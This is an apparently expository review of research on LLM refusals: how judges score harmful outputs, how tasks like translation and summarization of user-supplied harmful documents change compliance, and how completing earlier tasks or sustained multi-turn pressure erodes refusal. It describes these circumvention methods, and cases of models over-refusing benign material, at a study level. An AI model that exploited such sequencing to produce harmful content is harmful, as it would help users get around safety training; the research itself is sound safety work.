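Moderation models are classifiers that flag text in categories such as hate or violence. OpenAI offers one as an online service, and Meta's Llama Guard is a family of downloadable ones. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with human labels on 600 responses to routine tasks involving harmful documents. Two people labelled each response independently, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, their agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

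Some responses are hard to classify because the model refuses and then partly complies. It might refuse to translate a text but offer a "more polite" version that is still harmful, or decline to write a story and then supply a summary of it. A search for refusal phrases would count these responses as refusals.

Long documents cause a different problem, because a judge may need the document to understand the answer. For example, a response might repeat attack methods from a document on computer security to explain the defences. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *LongSafety* that a judge with a poor grasp of the document will mark such a response as unsafe. They split the judging among three copies of GPT-4o mini. The first lists the risks in the instruction, the second summarizes the relevant parts of the document, and the third reads both analyses and gives the verdict.

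The table shows how often judges agreed with human labels in three studies. Zhou and colleagues labelled the jailbreak responses. Their combined judge takes a majority vote of GPT-4, the HarmBench classifier and a model that detects contradictions.

| Judge | 300 jailbreak responses | 600 responses to tasks on harmful documents | 500 responses about long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 74% | – | – |
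| Llama Guard | 60% | below 73% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | about 80% | 84% |
| OpenAI moderation service | – | 81% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 80% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 80% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | 86% |
| ShieldLM, a safety classifier | – | – | 87% |
| The study's own combined judge | 82% | – | 92% |

The three-part judge leads the next best by 25 responses out of 500, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Without the document summary, its accuracy fell to 90%. Zhou and colleagues' combined judge leads by only about six responses out of 300, too few to establish that it is better. Both groups tested their judges on responses from their own experiments, so accuracy may be lower on other responses.

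Accuracy also varies with the material. Llama Guard 3 scored about 80% and 84% in the table, but *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that it agreed with human labels on 95% of 97 responses. The OpenAI service had an advantage in the test by Chu and colleagues because they had used it to select the harmful documents. It missed most of the harm in the jailbreak responses that Souly and colleagues collected, presumably because instructions for a crime need not contain hateful or violent language.

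Newer judges can still give different results. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored the same models with two recent judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and the resulting attack success rates differed by about 30% for two of the models.

### What judge errors do to a low rate

An accuracy of 90% sounds adequate, but it can badly distort the result when harmful responses are rare. Let *h* be the true share of harmful responses, *a* the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, and *b* the share of harmful responses that it misses. The judge then reports

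$$\text{reported rate}\;=\;h\,(1-b)\;+\;(1-h)\,a$$

If 5% of responses are harmful and the judge errs 10% of the time in each direction, it correctly flags 4.5% of all responses and wrongly flags another 9.5%. The reported rate is 14%, nearly three times the true one, and about two thirds of the flagged responses are harmless. If a defence then reduced the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only to 10.8%. At a true rate of 50%, the two kinds of error would cancel out.

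Real judges usually make one kind of error more often than the other. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language model judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 responses from models that accept audio. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. All 43 false alarms began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless related information, such as advice on prevention. If 5% of responses were actually unsafe, a judge with these error rates would flag about 18% as unsafe.

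False alarms inflate the reported success rate more when a study makes repeated attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses, independently each time, and a study counts a request as a success when any of ten responses is flagged, the study will report a 65% success rate for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

### Comparing figures across studies

Two success rates should be compared only if the same kind of judge produced both and they have the same denominator. A StrongREJECT average of 0.4 might mean that 40% of the answers were fully useful and the rest worthless, or that all were mediocre. Neither is equivalent to a 40% success rate in hand labels.

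Attacks should also be compared at the same number of attempts. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 attempts per request, while an attack that uses a fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both had five attempts, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional scenario 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate lines of search to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

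Researchers should try unmodified requests as many times as the attack, or they may credit the attack with successes that repetition alone would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. The usefulness judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and phrase matching counted at least one for all 50.

Whether prompts share a chat can matter as much as the attack. When Fu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 100 harmful documents in one long chat, it summarized 28 and translated 4. With a new chat for each document, it summarized 42 and translated 39, so most of the gap between the tasks disappeared.

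Comparisons within a single study are usually safer because the judge's errors affect both sides, but not when the attack changes how often the judge errs. Refusal suppression does this when the judge relies on phrase matching. Researchers can correct for this by labelling a sample of responses by hand, both with and without the attack. Chu and colleagues labelled responses by hand throughout their experiments on the length and mix of documents, because varying these also changed the responses in ways that made the automated judges unreliable.

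## The same harmful document under different tasks

A model may summarize a harmful document that it refuses to translate, though both tasks are routine. Fu and colleagues measured this gap in 2024, mainly on Meta's Llama 2 models, and found translation the safest task. In 2026 Chu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine models and found it the riskiest. Part of the reversal is due to the two groups counting different things. People also disagree about whether a model does anything wrong by translating a text its user already has, and OpenAI's published rules allow it in some cases.

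### The 2024 experiment

Fu and colleagues needed documents that a safety-trained model would normally refuse to write. To get them, they attacked two open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, using the 520 requests in AdvBench with added strings that a program had optimized to prevent refusals. The attacks produced 8,386 responses, and 6,985 remained after the researchers discarded those that were very repetitive or not in English.

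Many of these documents have similar content because they all came from about 500 requests, so the researchers sorted them into 1,000 clusters by meaning and took one document from each. They also took the 1,000 documents that an automated classifier rated most toxic and the 1,000 it rated least toxic, and called these sets the most and least harmful. Toxicity is an imperfect measure of harm, since bomb instructions in polite prose contain little abusive language. The last set was 1,000 long, unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection written by a model with little safety training.

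The two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, received each document with one of seven routine instructions or with no instruction. The translations were from English into Chinese, and another model wrote the questions for the question-answering task. The table gives the task process rate as a percentage.

| Task | 7B, all documents | 7B, most harmful | 7B, least harmful | 13B, all documents | 13B, most harmful |
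|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 26.0 | 17.4 | 39.0 | 28.5 | 23.2 |
| Judge the sentiment | 18.9 | 10.5 | 31.4 | 19.7 | 14.8 |
| Correct the capitalization | 16.1 | 7.1 | 30.6 | 22.0 | 16.3 |
| Answer a question | 12.8 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| Classify the topic | 12.7 | 7.1 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 12.6 |
| No instruction | 11.6 | 7.2 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| Write the next sentence | 8.7 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
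| Translate | 7.7 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 5.7 |

The 7B model summarized 17.4% of the most harmful documents and translated 2.3%. In a set with only one document per cluster, it summarized 31.6% and translated 10.1%, so the gap was not due to a few requests that produced many documents. The tasks also differed when the researchers averaged over five wordings of each instruction.

In nearly every comparison, the models summarized documents most often and translated them least often. One exception was the BeaverTails set, where the 7B model judged the sentiment of 34.9% of documents and summarized 34.4%. Another was the least harmful documents, where the 13B model translated slightly more often than it answered questions.

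Both models refused most of the time even when asked for a summary, so safety training for summarization was weak only compared with the other tasks. Adding a routine instruction can make a refusal more or less likely. The 7B model processed 11.6% of the documents sent without an instruction, 26.0% when asked for a summary, and 7.7% when asked for a translation.

The models did not refuse in proportion to the harm their output would contain. Summaries, translations and texts with corrected capitals, which keep much of the original, had the highest harmfulness scores. Fu and colleagues had expected the models to refuse these three tasks more often, but only translation fitted that expectation. Summarization and capitalization were among the tasks the models performed most often.

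The finding that translation is especially safe rests mainly on Llama 2, because the evidence from other models is weaker. Gemini Pro summarized far more documents than it translated only when it received them all in one long chat. With a new chat for each document, the gap was three documents out of 100, which could easily be chance. The researchers tested GPT-4 by hand on only a few examples. They left out Vicuna 7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Falcon-7B, which did almost every task on almost every document, because these models had too little safety training to compare.

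### Uneven training as an explanation

In Fu and colleagues' explanation, the gap arises because instruction tuning covers many tasks while safety training concentrates on short questions. On this view, the model learns to favour usefulness on some tasks and caution on others.

One test of this idea looked at document length. If safety training contains mostly short inputs, a model should refuse long documents less often, and Llama 2 did on most tasks. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the length of the input, not the task. A second analysis placed an unrelated document and its summary earlier in the conversation, and suggested that a model that has already complied with one request tends to comply with the next. That result is compatible with uneven safety training across tasks, but it could also occur if every task had received the same amount.

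The rest is inference, because the researchers did not count how often each task appears in Llama 2's training data. They did not train two copies of a model that differed only in which tasks the safety examples covered, which would be the most direct test.

Chu and colleagues later examined 500 entries from hh-rlhf, a large public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic released for this kind of training, and found none that resembled a translation task. This supports the claim that safety data rarely include such tasks, though finding none in 500 entries is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.6%. Companies may also use private data with a different mix of tasks.

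The imbalance explains the results for summarization and question answering better than the result for translation. Answering a question about a document resembles the question-and-answer format of safety training, and Llama 2 did this less often than it summarized. But Llama 2 refused translation most, even though translation is also a standard part of instruction tuning and, by the same account, rare in safety training. If the imbalance were the full explanation, Llama 2 should have refused translation about as rarely as summarization.

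Correcting capitals poses the opposite problem. Fu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rarely includes this task, so the model's tendency to be helpful should be weaker here. Llama 2 nevertheless did it more often than most of the other tasks. This may be because the researchers had converted the whole document to lower case, and safety training probably contains little text like that. If so, safety training has gaps in the text formats it covers as well as in the tasks.

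### The 2026 experiment

Chu and colleagues built their test set with an "uncensored" language model, which its developers had trained to comply with any request. The model wrote questions in ten categories of content that OpenAI's policies restrict, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The researchers kept 50 questions per category and had the model answer each one five times. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and these answers, which averaged about 311 tokens, became the test set. Two people checked 400 of them and, after discussion, agreed that all were harmful.

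Nine models each received every text nine times, with a different instruction each time, and produced 12,213 responses per model. The moderation service classified each response as harmful or not. The next table averages the results over the models. Groundedness is another model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how closely the harmful responses followed the user's text.

| Task | Harmful responses | Groundedness |
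|---|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Summarize | 40.0% | 4.96 |
| Explain with examples | 35.2% | 4.94 |
| Write a story based on the text | 32.5% | 4.75 |
| Polish the writing | 31.9% | 4.94 |
| Extend the text | 26.8% | 4.84 |
| Suggest how to spread the content to the public | 14.5% | 4.65 |
| Write posts in its style about an invented ethnic group | 9.5% | 3.02 |
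| Write posts on its topic about the same group | 7.1% | 3.19 |

Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless because none breaks OpenAI's usage policies apart from the text. That label fits translation and summarization better than advice on spreading the content, which is a troubling request when the content is hateful or encourages self-harm. The models gave fewer harmful responses to the tasks near the bottom of the table. They may have detected the danger, but they could also do some of these tasks harmlessly, for example by writing friendly posts about the invented group. Such responses lower the rate of harmful responses just as refusals do.

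Results varied even more between models than between tasks. The results below cover all nine tasks combined and, separately, three tasks in which the model may add content of its own.

| Model | All nine tasks | Explain | Extend | Advise on spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% | 57.2% | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 43.8% | 77.2% | 43.3% | 20.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.2% | 42.5% | 39.4% | 34.3% |
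| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% | 39.9% | 33.2% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% | 41.3% | 35.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 11.8% | 22.2% | 17.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.3% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Llama 3 had the lowest rate on either of the paper's measures, but the exact rate is uncertain. The paper reports 4.3%, but it also reports an average of 0.178 harmful responses per text, which works out to 2.0% over nine tasks.

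GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, gave harmful responses more often than GPT-4 Turbo from 2024. Violent and graphically violent texts made up 15% of the test set but accounted for about half of the increase. Texts that encourage self-harm or explain how to do it accounted for about another quarter. On sexual texts, GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful responses than GPT-4 Turbo.

Earlier updates had smaller effects. Three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.8%, 40.2% and 43.5%. Chu and colleagues note that the versions ranked in the same order on a public leaderboard of chat quality, and suggest that safety on this kind of content may trade off against usefulness. With only three versions, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

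Newer models also varied when researchers asked them to produce harmful arguments from scratch. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to argue for clearly harmful things, including torture and mass murder. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35% of them, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied.

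The contrast between GPT-5.1 there and GPT-5.2 in the document experiment fits the idea that a model can be strict about harmful text it would have to invent and permissive about text that a user supplies, but it is only suggestive because the models and subjects differ. Gemini 3 Pro was permissive in both settings. When it had to write posts about the invented ethnic group in the style of a harmful text, 41.4% of its responses were harmful, compared with 24.0% for Vicuna, the next highest. Its groundedness on that task was only 1.8, so it produced most of the harmful material itself rather than taking it from the supplied text.

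Chu and colleagues tested the difference between invented and supplied material more directly with 94 hateful texts and six models, and this time labelled the responses by hand. The models had to write posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied text alone or the text and their own knowledge. Restricting GPT-4 Turbo to the supplied text raised its rate of harmful responses by 32 percentage points. The increases were 23 points for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for Gemma, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave no harmful responses either way.

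The researchers conclude that models check supplied material less strictly than what they learned in training. Another possible reason is that a model not limited to the supplied material can fill the posts with harmless details and leave out the hateful ones.

The models could often recognize the harm. When the instruction told them to check the text before translating it, five of the six translated fewer than 5% of the hateful texts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%. Their verdicts matched their actions more than 93% of the time. The imbalance hypothesis therefore has to explain why models that had learned to identify such content did not reliably act on that knowledge when simply asked for a translation.

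The texts were artificial, and real users who submit harmful documents may phrase their requests differently and have other purposes. To check whether the machine-written style affected the results, Chu and colleagues compared 184 harmful posts from the message board 4chan with versions rewritten by an uncensored model. The rates barely differed, so the style probably did not distort the results. The comparison does not show how common such requests are in practice.

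### Why translation moved from safest to riskiest

The two experiments answer different questions. The task process rate ignores what the output contains, whereas the rate in the 2026 experiment requires the output to be harmful. If refusals themselves are harmless, the two are related by

$$\text{harmful response rate}\;=\;P\times q$$

where *P* is the task process rate and *q* is the share of processed outputs that the judge considers harmful. A faithful translation keeps everything in the document, so its *q* should be close to 1. A summary can leave out the worst passages, and its *q* should be lower. Counting harmful outputs therefore moves translation up the ranking even if the model refuses it just as often as before.

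The researchers' choice of texts strengthens this effect. The same moderation service that judged the outputs had already flagged every input, so an output that reproduces its input is likely to be flagged too.

In the 2026 averages, 51.2% of translations and 40.0% of summaries were harmful. These results establish that translation more often ends in a harmful output, but not that models now refuse it less often than summarization. With equal refusal rates, the same gap would appear if the service flagged 78 summaries for every 100 translations, which is quite plausible.

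Scoring can't explain the whole reversal, however. Llama 2 7B summarized 26.0% of the 2024 documents and translated 7.7%. Translation would come out ahead in that model's results only if the judge flagged summaries less than 30% as often as translations. The results for Qwen3 make this unlikely. The moderation service flagged its summaries for 74.0% of all texts, so *q* was at least 0.74 even if Qwen3 never refused. The earlier harmfulness scores also make it unlikely, since summaries and translations both scored at the high end.

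The moderation service may also have missed harmful translations because it had to judge them in Chinese. Human labellers found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated all 94 hateful texts, whereas the service's figure for the model's translations of the full test set was 79.6%. The two figures cover different sets of texts, so this is weak evidence, but missed harmful translations would make translation look safer than it was.

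The polishing result also suggests that the ranking depends on more than how much text the output keeps. A polished version preserves nearly the whole document, yet the rate was 31.9%, compared with 51.2% for translation. Presumably, the models refused to polish texts more often than they refused to translate them, or toned the texts down while polishing.

Document length probably explains little of translation's rise to first place. Fu and colleagues give an average length of 1,520 without naming a unit. Two of the documents they print are roughly 200 and 300 words long, which suggests that they counted characters. In that case, the documents were about as long as the 311-token texts of 2026. If the figure is in tokens, the 2024 documents were much longer. Longer documents tended to reduce refusals, so the shorter texts of 2026 should have led to more refused translations, which would have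 worked against the rise.

The choice of models matters more. Fu and colleagues excluded models that refused almost nothing, but the 2026 averages include Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When a model rarely refuses, the ranking of its tasks depends almost entirely on how much harmful content remains in the output, so translation ranks near the top. Even for Llama 2 7B, the only model in both experiments, the texts and scoring differ.

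When each document had its own chat, Gemini Pro had already translated nearly as many as it summarized. The low rate for translation may therefore be specific to Llama 2, possibly because of its limited Chinese. The translations that Fu and colleagues print contain many untranslated English words. A model that writes Chinese poorly gives Chinese openings a low probability, which leaves more probability for an English refusal. Newer models translate far better, so they would no longer have this problem. Comparing translation into Chinese with translation into a language that Llama 2 handles well would test this explanation, but both experiments used only Chinese.

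The results probably differ both because Llama 2 was unusually reluctant to translate compared with other models and because the 2026 measure favours tasks that preserve the original text. Neither experiment supports a general rule that translation is the safest or least safe task for refusal.

### Whether processing harmful text is a failure

The main objection to both experiments is that the user already has the text and learns nothing from a summary of it. There are also good reasons to process harmful material. Moderators have to read threats in languages they don't know, and historians summarize propaganda. One of the 2026 categories contains texts in which the writer expresses an intention to self-harm. If a friend receives such a message and can't read it, refusing to translate it could do more harm than translating it.

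The categories can include text that a model should not refuse. OpenAI's definition of violent content, which the 2026 experiment adopted, covers any text that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so an accurate news report could qualify. Chu and colleagues argue that the models had no reason to process their texts, which were severe violations rather than educational explanations. But training a model to refuse the whole category would also stop it from translating war reporting.

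The 2024 documents raise the same problem. Fu and colleagues print one that lists persuasion techniques, such as appealing to authority or scarcity, with a reminder to use them ethically. Llama 2 summarized it but refused to translate it. Many readers would consider the refusal the mistake.

One good reply to the objection is that translation gives a text new readers. Chu and colleagues give the example of methods for bullying people, which become usable in French-speaking communities once a model translates them from English. The new reader may also be the user, since someone who has a weapons manual in a language they can't read can't use the information until it is translated.

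The second reply is that some tasks add material. When asked to extend a text or explain it with examples, a model may supply details that the user lacked. Models seem to have done this less than the instructions might imply. Harmful extensions averaged 4.84 out of 5 for groundedness, so they mostly followed the supplied text. GPT-5.2 scored lower on this task, at 4.14, which suggests that it added more of its own material. The score doesn't show whether the additions were dangerous, since an invented anecdote and a missing technical step could lower it equally. Neither experiment measured whether anyone could do more harm with the output than with the original document.

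Chu and colleagues also argue from professional ethics that a model, like a professional translator, should stop when it encounters harmful content, however ordinary the task. They describe the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters as requiring members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on producing weapons. They also cite a US conviction for material support of al-Qaeda in a case that included the translation of extremist books and videos.

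The comparison is limited because a human translator usually knows who the client is and can ask what the translation is for, while a model often sees only the text and a one-line instruction. The conviction was for supporting a terrorist organization, so it does not imply that translating the same material for a court or a newspaper would be a crime. The code supports the claim that translation is not automatically neutral more strongly than it supports the claim that a model should refuse every text in ten broad categories.

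Developers' own rules also matter, because a response that follows them is not a failure of safety training, even if one thinks the rules are wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, divides the content it limits into three groups:

- **Prohibited content** consists only of sexual content involving minors. The model must never produce it, even by transforming text that a user supplies.
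- **Restricted content** includes detailed instructions for causing harm and sensitive personal data. The model must not generate it, except in specific cases where it transforms restricted text from the user.
- **Sensitive content**, such as erotica or gore, is acceptable in suitable contexts, including educational, medical and historical ones.

The exception applies because the user provided the text, not because the language changes. OpenAI treats restricted content in another language or in code as equivalent to the same content in plain English, so a user can't get weapon instructions by asking the model to write them in Chinese. A separate rule requires the model to treat instructions inside a quoted document as information and not to obey them. That rule protects users from manipulation through the document, but it doesn't determine whether the model may translate it.

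The 2026 test set left out material on child sexual abuse, the only kind of content that OpenAI completely bars its models from transforming. Some of GPT-5.2's harmful translations and summaries may therefore be what the company intended. The experiment classified texts by OpenAI's usage policies, which govern what people may do with its products. These can differ from the *Model Spec*'s rules for how the model should behave. For example, the model should answer a shopkeeper who asks how people shoplift. If someone uses the answer to steal, OpenAI regards that as misuse by the person, not misbehaviour by the model.

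The Model Spec's exception for transformations may help explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the exception among the rules of the February 2025 version, which came after GPT-4 Turbo and before GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but a framework describes intended behaviour and doesn't prove that this rule caused the change.

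The exception also can't account for the whole increase, because the rate of harmful responses rose on tasks that involve more than transforming a text. Between the two models, it rose from 12.0% to 35.4% for extending a text and from 5.1% to 17.9% for advice on spreading its content. Some of the extensions may have added only harmless material to a harmful text, but advice on spreading hateful or dangerous content gives the user something new, so the fact that they already had the text does not excuse it.

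The objection is even weaker when the user supplies no harmful text. *Internal Safety Collapse in Frontier Large Language Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that generated large amounts of harmful content because an otherwise ordinary professional task required it.

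## How finishing one task weakens refusal of the next

A model that refuses to translate a harmful document may translate it if the user asks for a summary first. Fu and colleagues tested this in the second half of their 2024 study by giving Llama 2 the same document twice in one conversation, first with a task it tended to accept and then with one it tended to refuse.

### A summary before another task

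The table gives task process rates on the 1,000 most harmful documents, first with no earlier task and then after a request for a summary.

| Next task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 2.3% → 21.0% | 5.7% → 11.0% |
| Answer a question | 9.4% → 19.9% | 9.2% → 19.8% |
| Summarize again | 17.4% → 18.8% | 23.2% → 21.7% |
| Correct the capitalization | 7.1% → 18.1% | 16.3% → 20.7% |
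| Classify the topic | 7.1% → 17.6% | 12.6% → 17.1% |
| No instruction | 7.2% → 8.1% | 7.9% → 12.1% |
| Write the next sentence | 5.1% → 8.1% | 10.5% → 10.7% |
| Judge the sentiment | 10.5% → 67.8% | 14.8% → 37.2% |

Fu and colleagues report that the 7B model's translation rate rose by 813%, but the model still refused about four documents in five. When the starting rate is close to zero, even a small gain is a large relative increase. On the least harmful documents, summarizing first raised the translation rate from 19.0% to 40.9%, a larger gain in percentage points but a relative increase of only 115%. The 13B model's translation rate rose by just 5 percentage points on the most harmful documents, although the paper calls the two models' results "essentially identical".

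After a summary, the 7B model's rates for translation, question answering, capitalization and topic all landed between 17.6% and 21.0%. That is close to the 17.4% of documents it would summarize in the first place, which suggests that the second response usually matched the first. The published averages can't confirm this, because they mix two kinds of conversation:

$$t \;=\; s\,a \;+\; (1-s)\,b$$

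Here *t* is the overall translation rate, *s* is the share of documents that the model summarized, and *a* and *b* are the translation rates after a completed summary and after a refused one. The paper gives *t* as 21.0% and *s* as 17.4% but doesn't give *a* or *b*. The model could have translated every document it had summarized and 4.4% of the rest. It could also have translated 21% of both groups, in which case its first response made no difference.

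The averages still imply that if the 13B model summarized its usual 23.2% of documents and then translated 11.0%, it must have refused to translate at least half of those it had just summarized. The 7B model's sentiment rate of 67.8% is so far above its summary rate that it must have judged the sentiment of about half of all the documents after refusing to summarize them. The jump in the sentiment rate is probably the least worrying figure in the table, because a model can call a text negative, and even explain that it is harmful, without helping anyone or using any of the refusal phrases the researchers searched for.

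Two earlier tasks usually had a larger effect than one. On the set with one document per cluster, the 7B model translated 10.1% of documents with no earlier task, 41.1% after a summary, and 61.0% after a summary and a sentiment judgement. Question answering rose from 10.2% to 34.5% and then 56.3%. On the BeaverTails documents, however, adding the second task left question answering at 33.3%. Fu and colleagues expect longer sequences to work better, but they did not test any.

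### What the order of the tasks rules out

Neither an extra turn nor repetition is enough to explain why finishing one task weakens refusal of the next. The researchers tried each task as the opening task on the BeaverTails documents. The 7B model accepted translation for only 7.7% of these documents, and opening with it lowered the acceptance rate for six of the eight tasks. The rate for question answering fell from 30.4% to 18.4%, and the rate for documents sent without an instruction fell from 32.1% to 13.8%. When the same translation was requested twice, the rate rose only slightly, from 7.7% to 8.6%.

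Sentiment is again the exception. Its rate rose to between 44.7% and 76.5% whichever task came first, so a second turn alone may be enough to raise it.

The tasks that the model accepted most often on their own also tended to raise its acceptance of later tasks the most. Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.93.

The comparison also shows that refusal does not weaken merely because the conversation contains harmful text. The user supplied the same document whichever task came first, yet the model completed later tasks more often after some first tasks and less often after others. The main difference was the model's first response, which was usually a refusal when the first task was translation. Refusing seems to carry over to the next task much as answering does, which would also explain why Gemini translated far fewer documents in one long chat than in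 separate chats.

### A harmless document first

Fu and colleagues began with an explanation they call context contamination. Once a model has responded to harmful material in one task, that exchange becomes part of the text it continues from, so the model may go on responding in the next task. If this is right, a first task with harmless material should do little to weaken refusal of the next.

The researchers tested the idea by using one fixed document for the first two tasks, a summary and a sentiment judgement, and a different document for the final task. In one version the fixed document was the most harmful they had, and in another a harmless text. The table gives the 7B model's task process rates on the 1,000 most harmful documents.

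| Final task | No earlier tasks | Earlier tasks on the same document | Earlier tasks on a fixed harmful document | Earlier tasks on a fixed harmless document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 17.4% | 47.5% | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| Translate | 2.3% | 36.7% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Answer a question | 9.4% | 39.4% | 37.3% | 44.4% |
| Classify the topic | 7.1% | 34.2% | 33.4% | 40.5% |
| Correct the capitalization | 7.1% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 29.4% |
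| No instruction | 7.2% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Write the next sentence | 5.1% | 11.7% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Judge the sentiment | 10.5% | 57.8% | 76.9% | 83.7% |

The harmless document worked better than the harmful one for every final task except summarization. Contamination can't be the main cause, since those conversations contained nothing harmful until the last request. A habit of compliance fits the results better, and Fu and colleagues likewise suggest that the model has a kind of inertia. This could arise because text in which one party has carried out two tasks on request usually continues with that party carrying out the third, and the model is likely to continue the conversation in the same way.

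The researchers used only one harmless document and one very harmful one, so the gap of a few points between the two could come from differences in length or subject. The habit's effect is also limited. The model had no obvious reason to refuse either task on the harmless document, but it still refused to translate 56% of the harmful documents that followed.

Fu and colleagues add that the model may continue to answer without reassessing whether the new input is harmful. But it still seems to take harm into account, since after the same harmless opening it translated 68.4% of the least harmful documents and 43.9% of the most harmful. An answer also doesn't prove that a model failed to recognize the harm. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models identified harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify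 them, yet often complied with such requests. Those tests used single requests, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens after a model completes an earlier task.

All the openings asked for the same two tasks on a document. Without a different kind of opening as a control, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a habit of performing such tasks from the effect of any friendly exchange.

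### Momentum in newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this sequence of tasks on a model released since the start of 2025. Related experiments on current models have produced conflicting results.

The strongest evidence for momentum comes from Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, for restricted technical instructions. Average compliance rose from 47% to 83% when an easier request of the same kind and its answer came first. They deliberately chose requests that the models refused only some of the time, so the gain would probably be smaller for requests that a model almost always refuses.

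Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found the reverse with a different opening. Nine models, including the same three, first answered a harmless factual question about a type of institution, such as airlines. The user then asked for an opinion that models often decline to give, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Compliance fell on all nine, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points, with the largest fall on GPT-5 mini, from 46.0% to 11.5%. On the same version of that model, the easier request used by Meincke and colleagues had raised the share of requests it did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%.

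The two studies asked for different things, and an opinion about a company is much less dangerous than restricted instructions. Most of the refusals in Jordan's study were about a lack of evidence for a verdict, and a factual exchange may have made the models stricter about evidence. The openings also differed. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Meincke and colleagues, the earlier exchange was an example of the kind of work the user wanted next, whereas in Jordan's it was a different kind of task. All three results would fit a narrower habit, in which a model that has just done one kind of task is more likely to do another like it, but answering an ordinary question does not have this effect.

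Other results also suggest that ordinary conversation does little to weaken refusal. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), 93.0% of harmful requests triggered a refusal signal inside the model, and 89.5% still did when they came after a harmless question on the same subject and the model's answer. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested whether models kept to custom rules of behaviour. Simple multi-turn conversations hardly changed the violation rate for five of six models, but raised it from 3.9% to 7.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same model broke the rules in 76.8% of cases against an automated attacker that planned its messages.

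Evidence that refusals persist is also mixed. Jordan had each model refuse an unrelated request before the test request. This lowered compliance significantly on five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, but raised it by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5. Jordan also cites an analysis of attacks in several languages, in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. Some of that gap must come from differences between the requests, since those the model refuses at first are likely to be harder to get answered.

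A model does not always stick to a first answer that breaks a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules? (2026)* found that most of the agents it tested often corrected such answers when a user neutrally asked them to check again. The GLM model, however, tended to keep its violations and abandon answers that had followed the rules.

### Longer conversations

Sustained pressure gives a clearer result. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), Salmani and Lewis tested three open models on two opening requests, with a second copy of each model playing a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time, their sixth replies 38% to 61%, and their fifty-first replies 15% to 44%. These figures are rates for individual replies, not running totals, so they avoid a problem that *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out, which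 is that attacks over many turns can look stronger just because they get more attempts.

The safe-reply rate kept falling even as the simulated user's messages became milder, which suggests that the conversation history mattered as well as the latest message. It is unclear whether earlier compliance contributed to the decline, because a mild message can still pursue the original goal by referring back to it, and a single automated judge classified everything. Most of these conversations also began with a refusal, so any tendency to keep refusing did not last when the user kept asking.

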